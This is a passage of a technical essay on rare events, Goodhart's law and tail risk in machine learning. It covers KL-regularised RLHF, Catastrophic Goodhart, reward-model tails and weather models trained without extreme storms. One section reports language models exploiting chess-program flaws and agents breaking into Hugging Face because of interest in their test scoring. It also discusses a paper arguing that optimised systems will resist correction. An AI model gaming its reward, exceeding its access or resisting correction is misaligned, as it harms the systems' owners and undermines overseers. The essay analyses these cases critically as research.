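Matthiesen and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about rare events because they make a different assumption about losses. Their proof holds the loss from an event fixed as its probability ε shrinks, so the event's weight in the target goes to zero. In the forest model, the loss in a region with no protection is infinite, so the best design never leaves a region unprotected if sparks can land there.

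Whether this leads to neglect depends on the cost of preparing. Suppose preparation reduces the loss in the event by b and costs c at all other times. It lowers the expected loss only if

ε·b > (1 − ε)·c

For the power company, storm cover costs 1 unit on an ordinary day and saves 999 on a storm day, so it breaks even at one storm day in 1,000. Minimising expected cost would favour System A if storms came once in 500 days, and System B if they came once in 2,000. If c is zero, because the skills that work on ordinary days also work in the storm, there is no trade-off, though the target still gives little reason to prepare.

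The proof also requires a finite expected loss, which rules out a power law with an exponent of 1 or less. With an exponent of 1.2, the expected loss is finite, but the worst millionth of cases still accounts for 10% of it, so anyone minimising the true expected loss would have a strong reason to care about them.

In practice, though, engineers minimise the average over a record, so a year's record without a storm gives storms zero weight. A record with one stormy day gives them a weight of 1/365, nearly three times their true frequency. This dependence on the record is probably a bigger problem than the limit in the proof, because it affects even moderately rare events.

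Matthiesen and colleagues also assume that coping with an extreme event requires very different actions from normal operation. They admit that this assumption may be too pessimistic for large language models, which can handle unfamiliar inputs better than statistical learning theory would suggest. For the most extreme events, they see learning during operation as the only option left within statistical machine learning. But a system that learns this way has to try things out, and a mobile network might cut off rescue workers at a critical moment while it tests an unreliable setting.

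### Antifragility and the claim that black swans are unavoidable

Jin and Lee are more hopeful about learning from shocks. They argue that AI safety should aim for *antifragility*, Taleb's word for gaining from disorder. A robust system withstands a shock, a resilient one recovers from it, and an antifragile one improves because of it. They recommend continual stress tests, outside testers who attack the system, and regular updates to the developers' assessment of possible threats.

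Part of their case is the theorem mentioned earlier, from which they infer that black swans are inevitable. The theorem uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action at each step and collects rewards. The agent plans with a distorted copy of the real process, in which some probabilities and rewards are wrong. The *robustness gap* is

Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†),

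where V is a plan's expected total reward in the real process, π\* is the truly best plan and π† is the plan that looks best in the distorted copy. Jin and Lee define a black swan as a large gap.

Jin and Lee adapt their theorems from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), which proves that distortion doesn't change the best plan if there is only one step or only two states. With three states and two steps, it does change the best plan for some probabilities and rewards, but the paper's result doesn't show that the change is harmful. In Jin and Lee's stronger version, the change is catastrophic in *any* environment with at least three states and two steps. Taken literally, this can't be right, because no plan is worse than any other if every action earns the same reward. They also require that the environment allow severe, unlikely outcomes, which rules out this example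 but doesn't answer the earlier objection about real systems.

Another result gives a minimum for the gap in true value between the best plan and the one the agent chooses. Suppose the agent chooses a plan that looks worth 100 but is worth 40, while the best plan looks worth 95 and is worth 90. The agent overrates its own plan by 60, misjudges the best plan by 5, and rates its own plan 5 points above the best one. Subtracting both 5s from 60 gives a gap of at least 50. The arithmetic is correct, but the gap is large because the example assumes that the agent badly overrates its plan.

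Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error that misperception causes, and this bound falls to zero as perception improves. Misperception can also make people too cautious. In the paper's insurance example, most people would pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10.

Jin and Lee's better evidence is historical. Researchers discovered that attackers could fool AI models with tiny changes to images, then with altered physical objects, and then with hidden triggers planted during training. According to Jin and Lee, the field considered each kind of attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. This history is a good reason to expect more surprises where intelligent attackers are looking for weaknesses, but a weaker reason to expect them from floods or power cuts.

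### Learning from shocks that can be ruinous

Taleb and Douady's definition of antifragility requires that a system gain from variability in good outcomes and suffer only limited harm from bad ones. Jin and Lee instead call a system antifragile if its average *regret*, the shortfall compared with the best available plan, falls over time. Under their definition, a chess program that improves with practice would qualify even if it had never been exposed to a shock.

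An earlier definition, in *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024), does involve variability. It allows regret to grow as the environment changes more, but only at a decreasing rate. For example, four times as much change might only double the regret. A system can therefore meet this definition and still do worse as the environment changes more.

Jin also discusses the objection that known mathematical limits make even this impossible. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin decides each day which of two actions is right, and the wrong one brings a loss of 1. No learner can do better than an average loss of one half per day, while a learner that knew each result in advance would lose nothing. After T days the expected regret, which is the gap between their total losses, is T/2, so it grows in proportion to the number of changes. Jin replies that real environments usually have patterns that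 a system can learn, such as gradual change or hidden causes. That is often true, but Jin also warns that assuming smooth and predictable change may exclude the surprises at issue. Jin and Lee accept that perfect avoidance is unrealistic and describe antifragile methods as an open problem.

A system also has to survive a shock to learn from it. Suppose the first shock has a 10% chance of destroying a system, and each shock it survives halves the risk from the next. Over an endless series of shocks, 19% of such systems are destroyed, more than half of them by the first shock. Without learning, 65% would be destroyed within ten shocks. Learning clearly helps here, but it can't reduce the risk from the first shock. Anyone who examines only the survivors will find that all of them became stronger. Lee and colleagues rule out permanent ruin in their theorem on how soon an agent will meet a black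 swan, because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in one step.

Jin acknowledges the danger of irreversible errors and recommends letting systems fail in simulations or small trials, where people can repair the failures. Jin and Lee suggest isolated test networks for power grids and releasing updates to a few users at a time. These precautions are sensible, but a simulator can produce only the shocks that its builders' rules allow. A gradual release limits the damage from a faulty update but reveals only the problems that occur during the rollout.

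Robustness is a more modest goal, which means keeping harm below a set limit for a stated range of shocks, including the first one. Engineers can check this in advance, but only for shocks within that range. A robust system doesn't necessarily improve after a shock. A cap on losses, such as a gambler's fixed stake, holds for shocks of any size.

Robustness has to come first if the worst failure is irreversible, but a system that faces many small, repairable failures, such as a spam filter, may gain more by learning from each one. Jin and Lee also see the two goals as complementary, and accept that robustness alone may be enough in stable environments.

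### When optimisation does not cause fragility

Optimisation makes a system fragile when harm grows faster than the size of the shock, protecting against the shock has a downside in normal conditions, and the optimisation target omits the shock or gives it too little weight. The argument fails if any of these conditions is missing. For example, the first would be missing for a help desk that paid an outside firm a fixed fee per request. Its spending would rise in proportion to requests, so alternating between 75 and 95 requests would cost the same on average as a steady 85.

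Changing the target can also solve the problem. Suppose the desk's owner chose a capacity of 100 because it minimised the combined cost of staff and waiting at a steady 85 arrivals. If the owner instead minimises the average of that cost over 75 and 95 arrivals, the best capacity rises to about 107, and the mean time, averaged over the two levels, falls from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. The owner is still minimising an average. Training objectives that give extra weight to the worst cases, which a later section covers, take this approach further.

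However, the larger desk is designed only for its target range. At 110 arrivals an hour its queue also grows without limit, though by 3 requests an hour instead of 10.

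## When the measured target itself is wrong in the extremes

In many systems, the measured target is partly wrong. A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers may train it on a score that predicts which answers people will prefer, and this score is too high for some answers and too low for others. These errors do little harm on typical answers, but training favours the answers with the highest scores, and those scores are more likely to be too high.

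### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measured target can go wrong. In *regressional Goodhart*, which affects every inexact measure, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who picks the options with the highest measure also picks options with lucky noise, so their true values are lower than their measured ones.

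In *extremal Goodhart*, the relation between measure and goal is different at extreme values than in the range where people observed it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. A formula that links measured wind to damage in ordinary gales would then fail in a hurricane. (The other forms involve interventions that break the link between measure and goal, and other people who game the measure.)

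### How much of a high score is real

Let the measured target be U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error in its score. If V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average. Options with U = 10 therefore have an average V of 5, and average V keeps rising as the score rises.

Now suppose the error follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with fat tails and a tail exponent of 3.

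| Score U | Average V with normal error | Average V with Student t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With the Student t error, the true value V rises until the score reaches about 3, then falls back towards zero, the average of all options. A score of 10 requires an error of 10 if V is 0 and an error of 9 if V is 1. A Student t error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as one of 10, so the score is hardly evidence that V is high. If the error were normal, 9 would be about 13,000 times as likely as 10, and the score would be strong evidence.

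The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the Student t error has three times the variance of the normal error and produces a score of 10 or more about once in 900 options, compared with about once in a trillion for the normal error. Keeping the top-scoring 1 in 900 options gives an average true value of 2.4 with the normal error and 0.3 with the Student t error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak if selecting harder on the measure is merely useless and strong if it does harm. In one of their examples, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the measure's error follows a power law. As selection gets stricter, the average goal first rises, then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. They also derive a rule of thumb for such errors. If the measure and goal have correlation ρ, keeping less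 than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%.

### KL regularisation

Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and engineers then train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the version before this stage of training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

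D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the base model gives output x and P(x) is the probability that the new model does. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. Its unit is the nat. With *KL regularisation*, training maximises the average reward minus β·D, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that training on an ordinary reward model gives much better results with the penalty than without it. But the divergence it penalizes is an average over the new model's outputs, so a change that affects one answer in a thousand adds little to it unless the base model almost never gave the new answer.

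### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this KL penalty still works if the reward is badly wrong for a few outputs. They proved that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

Their proof constructs such a model. It behaves almost exactly like the base model, but outputs with rewards above some threshold t have a total probability of c/t, where c is a constant. These outputs add at least about c to the average reward, however high t is. The divergence is roughly

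(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / Q(reward > t)].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10 and a base model whose rewards follow the earlier Student t distribution.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
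| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

If rewards followed the standard normal distribution, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed quantities in general, a small divergence means a small change in the average. So if V is light-tailed and only the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, a new model with a divergence near zero has almost the same average V as the base model, however high its reward. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

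A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they also have to show that such a model can produce the required mixture of texts. They multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce exactly this mixture.

The paper's result for light tails is reassuring. If the true value V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the best model's average V rises without limit as engineers relax the penalty. The best model multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), so when V and X are independent, a high true value raises an output's probability as much as an equally high error does.

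The same division appears if engineers drop the penalty and instead discard every output that scores below a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average V of the remaining outputs returns to its original level if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, but grows without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential. As in the first table, when the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from an extremely large error and an ordinary V.

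The theorems about heavy tails show that bad models exist, but they don't show that training finds them. In ordinary training, Kwa and colleagues expect reward and divergence to grow together, which may allow V to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do, because the model can then gain more reward from enlarging its rare errors than from improving its answers.

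### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring result needs the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They give a counterexample in which V is standard normal. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. An option can score 8 or more by being truly exceptional, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁵, or by being ordinary and lucky, which has a chance of about 4 in 100,000. Nearly all the high scorers are therefore ordinary. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of their average V. It should be 1, because options with V near 1 need slightly less luck than other ordinary ones, but in either case the true value stops rising.)

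Something similar can spoil *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and both are normal. With a few answers, the higher average usually wins. With many, the highest score comes from far out in the tail, where the wider spread wins. Their approximation puts the crossover at

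N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

which is exp(1/0.18), or about 260 answers. As N grows beyond that, the chance of picking a right answer falls towards zero, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

When the error depends on the true value, a thinner-tailed error can even be worse than a heavier-tailed one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the error follows a power law whose largest values occur mostly when the true value is small. In this example, a very high score is mainly a sign of a very low true value, especially when the tail is thinner. If the smallest possible error is 1 and only options scoring above 100 are kept, their average true value is about 1/10,000 with a tail exponent of 2, but about 1/100,000,000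 with the thinner tail of exponent 4.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the true value falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simpler way for such errors to arise. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a measure can correlate fairly well with the goal across all options and still be disastrously wrong about the option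 it ranks highest.

### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the small model's scores for random token strings. Starling's scores for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

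The researchers also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. Keeping only the top-scoring one in about 630,000 of the chatbot's own texts would produce the same divergence but raise the average reward much more.

This is decent evidence against heavy tails in ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out very rare extreme rewards. By the rule of three, finding no extreme reward in 16,000 texts only limits the share of texts with one to about 0.02%, and training could find rarer ones. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed reward also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely.

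*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) agrees with the earlier measurement, finding that the top 20% of a newer reward model's scores for answers to competition mathematics questions closely fit a normal curve. A close fit across the top fifth doesn't establish that the curve holds for one-in-a-million answers.

But light tails haven't prevented failures. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising too much against small reward models makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and true value are not independent. *Whether or Where?* (2026), which covers 13 reward models, finds that the damage also depends on which model wrote the answers. When the reward model Eurus-RM-7B picked among 32 solutions to programming problems, accuracy was 17.8 percentage points below its peak for solutions by Claude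 3 Haiku, but only 1.1 points below for solutions by Llama 3 8B. The wrong solutions with the highest scores tended to be polished, so a quick check for garbled text would not have caught them.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to create heavy tails artificially, because common reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They raised the size of each reward to a power of up to 10, which stretches the extremes but keeps the ranking of answers. When they trained with a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

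The stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off when the penalty was based on the *Rényi divergence*. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the new model's outputs, so it is large if even a rare output has become enormously more likely. In the example with the threshold t, it rises from 9.1 nats in the top row of the table to 18.3 nats in the bottom row, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

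Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a language model to produce nonsense strings that a reward model scores highly. Here the heavy tail came from the optimisation itself, not from artificial stretching. But the language models they trained had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they used another reward model in place of human judgement. Their mathematical guarantee for the Rényi penalty also doesn't cover fat tails, because it assumes that extreme rewards become rare faster than any power law.

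Engineers can also change the reward model instead of the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes a reward model adjusted to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Training on this model worked better without KL regularisation.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found heavy tails in the severity of language models' errors, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. In 85 pairs of openly available models with matching accuracy, the severity distributions clearly differed. Larger models' errors had a heavier upper tail of severity, but because these models made fewer errors overall, they didn't necessarily make a greater number of severe ones. Most of the fitted distributions were lognormal or stretched exponential rather than power laws.

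### The argument for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the mathematical results to argue that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Some gap between target and goal is inevitable, because training with finite data and computing power never meets its objective exactly, and no formal objective captures everything that developers want. The paper considers it plausible that under strong optimisation this gap makes further progress on the target harmful by default. Since nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, the paper proposes stopping training early or restricting the capacity of models. Otherwise, it argues, capable systems will come to resist correction, and people will irreversibly lose control of them.

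They are right that a gap is inevitable, but that doesn't determine how thick its tail is or how it depends on the true value. They expect the worst because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the target leaves open. This is a reason for suspicion, not a measurement, and the rewards that researchers have measured mostly look light-tailed. Not every harmful case ends in catastrophe. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with the evenly spread goal, too much selection only cancels the earlier gains. However, the examples in which the error depends on the true value show that light tails don't guarantee safety.

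Maier and colleagues also cite behaviour in real systems. Language models told to beat a chess program often exploited flaws in the game's software once they were likely to lose by legal play. In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tied the break-in mainly to the agents' interest in how their test was scored. These cases confirm that pursuing a score can lead to unintended behaviour, but not that more optimisation generally makes that behaviour more harmful.

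The proposal is also hard to apply, because developers can't check whether a limit lies before the point where harm begins unless they can locate that point. They can instead watch for it during use. For example, Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover in best-of-N selection by fitting two normal curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are right. A separate evaluation during training can show when quality starts to fall. These methods work for errors common enough to affect average quality, but they would miss a new kind of harm that occurs once in a million uses. The case for a safety margin is much stronger for such harm, although the theorems can't be used to determine how wide the margin should be.

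### Targets that pay for hidden losses

Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because bounded rewards have no heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive to account for huge losses. Suppose a trading policy gains 1 in 99 months out of 100 and loses 120 in the other. It averages (99 − 120)/100, or −0.21 a month. If engineers clip each month's reward to between −1 and 1, as researchers do with Atari game scores, the average reward becomes (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98.

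A short record has the same effect without any clipping, as with the power company's System B. If the months are independent, there is a 70% chance (0.99³⁶) that 36 months pass without a loss and the record shows only a steady gain of 1 a month.

Selection makes this worse. Suppose a firm compares 100 such policies with 100 sound ones, whose monthly results are normal with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. After three years, about 70 of the losing policies still have clean records, while only about 7 of the sound ones have averaged 1 or more. If the firm keeps every policy with an average of at least 1, about 70 of the 77 it keeps will lose money in the long run. (This assumes that the losses strike independently. If one crash hits all the losing policies together, there is a 70% chance that the firm sees no losses at all and keeps all 100.)

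Adjusting for risk doesn't help if the adjustment relies on the same record. The *Sharpe ratio*, a standard measure of investment performance, divides an investment's average return in excess of a safe asset's by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If the safe asset returns zero, the true monthly ratio in this example is about −0.02. But 36 equal gains have a standard deviation of zero, so the measured ratio is infinite.

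Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) showed in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* how fund managers without skill can deliberately raise their Sharpe ratios. They can give up the chance of large gains and accept rare large losses in return for steady income. For instance, they can sell options, contracts that pay the buyer if prices move far enough, collecting a premium each month but paying out heavily in a crash. They can also take less risk after a lucky start, so that later results dilute their good average less.

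Goetzmann and his co-authors proposed an alternative measure that gives large losses much more weight, so that managers without skill can't raise their average score by these methods. That average covers all the records a strategy might produce, including those with a crash. In the example, the 30% of records that contain a loss would score terribly, but the other 70% contain no loss to penalise, so those policies would still look excellent.

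## Experiments that keep extreme cases out of training

To test whether a model can learn to handle extreme events from milder ones alone, researchers remove the extreme cases from the training data, train a model on the rest and test it on extreme cases. If this model fails and a second one trained on the full data passes the same test, the missing cases are the likely reason for the failure.

Engineers usually split their data at random, so the training and test cases contain similar extremes. Ordinary tests therefore can't show how a model handles extremes that were missing from its training data. Real disasters can't show this clearly either, because a model can fail in one for other reasons, such as poor measurements.

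Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe an early example from 2019. Scher and Messori trained a neural network on the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

Over time, x, y and z trace a path shaped like a pair of butterfly wings. A network trained on the whole path reproduced it almost perfectly, but one trained without part of the path did very badly on that part. The same three equations hold everywhere on the path, so a network that had learned them would have reproduced the missing part too.

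### A weather model trained without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a full weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and estimates their values six hours later. Feeding each estimate back into the model extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

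Meteorologists rate hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above. The researchers counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They prepared five training sets from global snapshots of the weather.

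| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, 25% of the data |
| Random | 25% of the data at random, but none of the snapshots with strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Snapshots with such storms in the Western Pacific, about half as many as in the "no strong storms" set |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Snapshots with such storms in the North Atlantic, about 9% as many as in the "no strong storms" set |

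The random set is a control. Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing the strong storms also removes a quarter of the ordinary weather, and that loss alone might have harmed the forecasts. (The control is slightly generous, because strong-storm snapshots make up a third of its data instead of a quarter. The models trained on the full set did about as well, so this hardly matters.)

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each training set, each from different random starting values. Training one copy took about a week on four specialised chips. The researchers tested all 25 copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each copy forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

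Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of the 20. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets went below 970 hPa, although about a day late. When strong storms were left out of training, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, and none went below 980 hPa in five days. The paper describes the forecast storm as a moderate Category 3, while Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues put it in the Category 2 range in a later account for a general audience.

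The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening on the first day, but it slowed sharply near that threshold. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, the starting state already contained a storm stronger than any in training, and the models predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

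The sample is effectively 20 storms, because forecasts of the same storm are closely related. At 95% confidence, a model that fails on all 20 could still succeed on up to 14% of such storms. That uncertainty is small compared with the difference in results between the training sets.

### What ordinary scores didn't reveal

The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on standard measures of accuracy, both globally and in the tropics. They were also about as good at forecasting Category 1 and 2 storms, and at predicting the paths of the Category 5 storms whose strength they got wrong. A weather office comparing the models on these scores would have had no reason to prefer one trained on the full data.

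The forecasts also gave no warning, showing a believable, ordinary storm when a devastating one was coming. Forecasters often treat disagreement between forecasts as a sign of uncertainty, but all 255 forecasts of Lee from these models were wrong in the same direction.

D'Amour and colleagues had described a related problem in 2020. They called a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. One of their examples was a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infected people recover at a rate of γ per day. Early on, the number of infected people grows as e^((β − γ)t), so the early data reveal only the difference between β and γ. The share of the population infected at the peak depends on their ratio R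 = β/γ:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

The peak is 15% with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 but only 3% with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.3, even though the early growth is identical. A hospital planning its beds from the early data couldn't tell which peak to expect.

Developers can train several copies of a model, such as the image classifiers described earlier, and look for inputs on which the copies disagree, but this comparison can't reveal an error that all the copies share. In the storm experiment, all five copies trained without strong storms failed in the same way because their data had the same gap. Running several of them in parallel would not have helped, since they would have failed together.

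### Strong storms elsewhere

The models that failed had been trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 hurricane's. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds depend much less on pressure than a hurricane's do. A hurricane draws its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its winds get stronger as its pressure falls.

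Storms of the same kind in another ocean helped much more. Models trained without strong Pacific storms still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in the Western Pacific would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. Models trained without strong Atlantic storms did the same in the North Atlantic. Forecasts from both were weaker than those from models trained on the full set, though they were about as good for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between oceans surprising because the inputs implicitly contain location, so the models could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer intense storms in training.

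The rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 is a real-world example of an extreme missing from the training data. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, studied how three AI models forecast the event. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm.

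Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm. The third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 mm.

There are two ways a model could have predicted so much more rain than Dubai had ever had. It could have learned from lighter rain around Dubai and continued the pattern upward, which is *extrapolation*. Or it could have learned from similar storms elsewhere that brought as much rain or more, which is *transfer* (the study calls it "translocation"). The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain as Dubai's, and the heaviest brought 126 mm in 12 hours.

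The study's evidence for transfer is plausible but weaker than the evidence from the hurricane experiment. The researchers calculated how much a small change in the weather at each point on the globe would alter the predicted rain at Dubai. In both successful models, even distant regions had some influence. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models learned from those regions. Such influence may not even be necessary for transfer, since a network that applies the same learned weights everywhere could use in Dubai what it learned from a storm in Florida. They also briefly retrained models on altered data and report that they found further evidence of transfer. Retraining from scratch without the similar storms would have been a cleaner test, but it required too much computing.

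### Why the heaviest rain is hard to predict

Sun and colleagues tested for extrapolation on the five heaviest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included heavier storms. A model that underestimates rare events within the range of its training data seems unlikely to predict stronger ones outside it.

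However, part of the shortfall comes from training on squared error. Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring squares, each equally likely. A forecast of 100 mm in one square has a total squared error of 0 if it picks the right square and 20,000 if it picks the wrong one, or 10,000 on average. A forecast of 50 mm in each square always has an error of 5,000. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither square will get 50 mm. The location is less certain in longer-range forecasts, so smoothing out the peak reduces the expected error more.

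FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation. It predicted 44 mm one day ahead, well above the local maximum in its training data, but only about 25 mm five days ahead. The event was equally rare for both forecasts, so rarity alone can't explain the low five-day figure. The researchers accept that smoothing may have hidden some ability to extrapolate. The hurricane experiment largely avoids this problem, because the models trained on the full data also smooth their forecasts but still predicted much stronger storms.

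| Test | Relevant cases in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storms, no strong storms in training | Weaker hurricanes, and equally deep storms of another type | Strength badly underestimated |
| Category 5 storms, none that strong from the same ocean in training | Equally strong hurricanes in other oceans | Partly successful |
| Dubai, five days ahead (GraphCast and AIFS) | Less rain locally, as much or more in similar storms elsewhere | Over 50 of 60 mm |
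| Five heaviest storms of the same type (GraphCast) | Similar storms with even more rain | 30 to 60 mm instead of 90 to 100 |

So whether an event is a gray swan for a model depends on all of its training data, not only on the local record. These studies didn't test finance, but if the same holds there, a lender's model would learn more about a housing crash from a crash in a similar country than from many mild downturns at home.

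Mayilvahanan's experiment with CLIP and drawings, described earlier, also tests transfer, because drawings are a different kind of picture rather than more extreme photographs.

### Accuracy without the physics

One might hope that a model with accurate forecasts has learned the laws of the atmosphere, which also hold in extreme storms. Sun and colleagues checked one of these laws, which relates pressure to wind in a hurricane above the layer of air near the surface:

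g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. The Category 5 storms in ERA5 follow this law closely. The forecast storms didn't within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. Training on the full set made the forecasts much better but no more consistent with this law, so enforcing it during training might not be enough to predict unseen storms.

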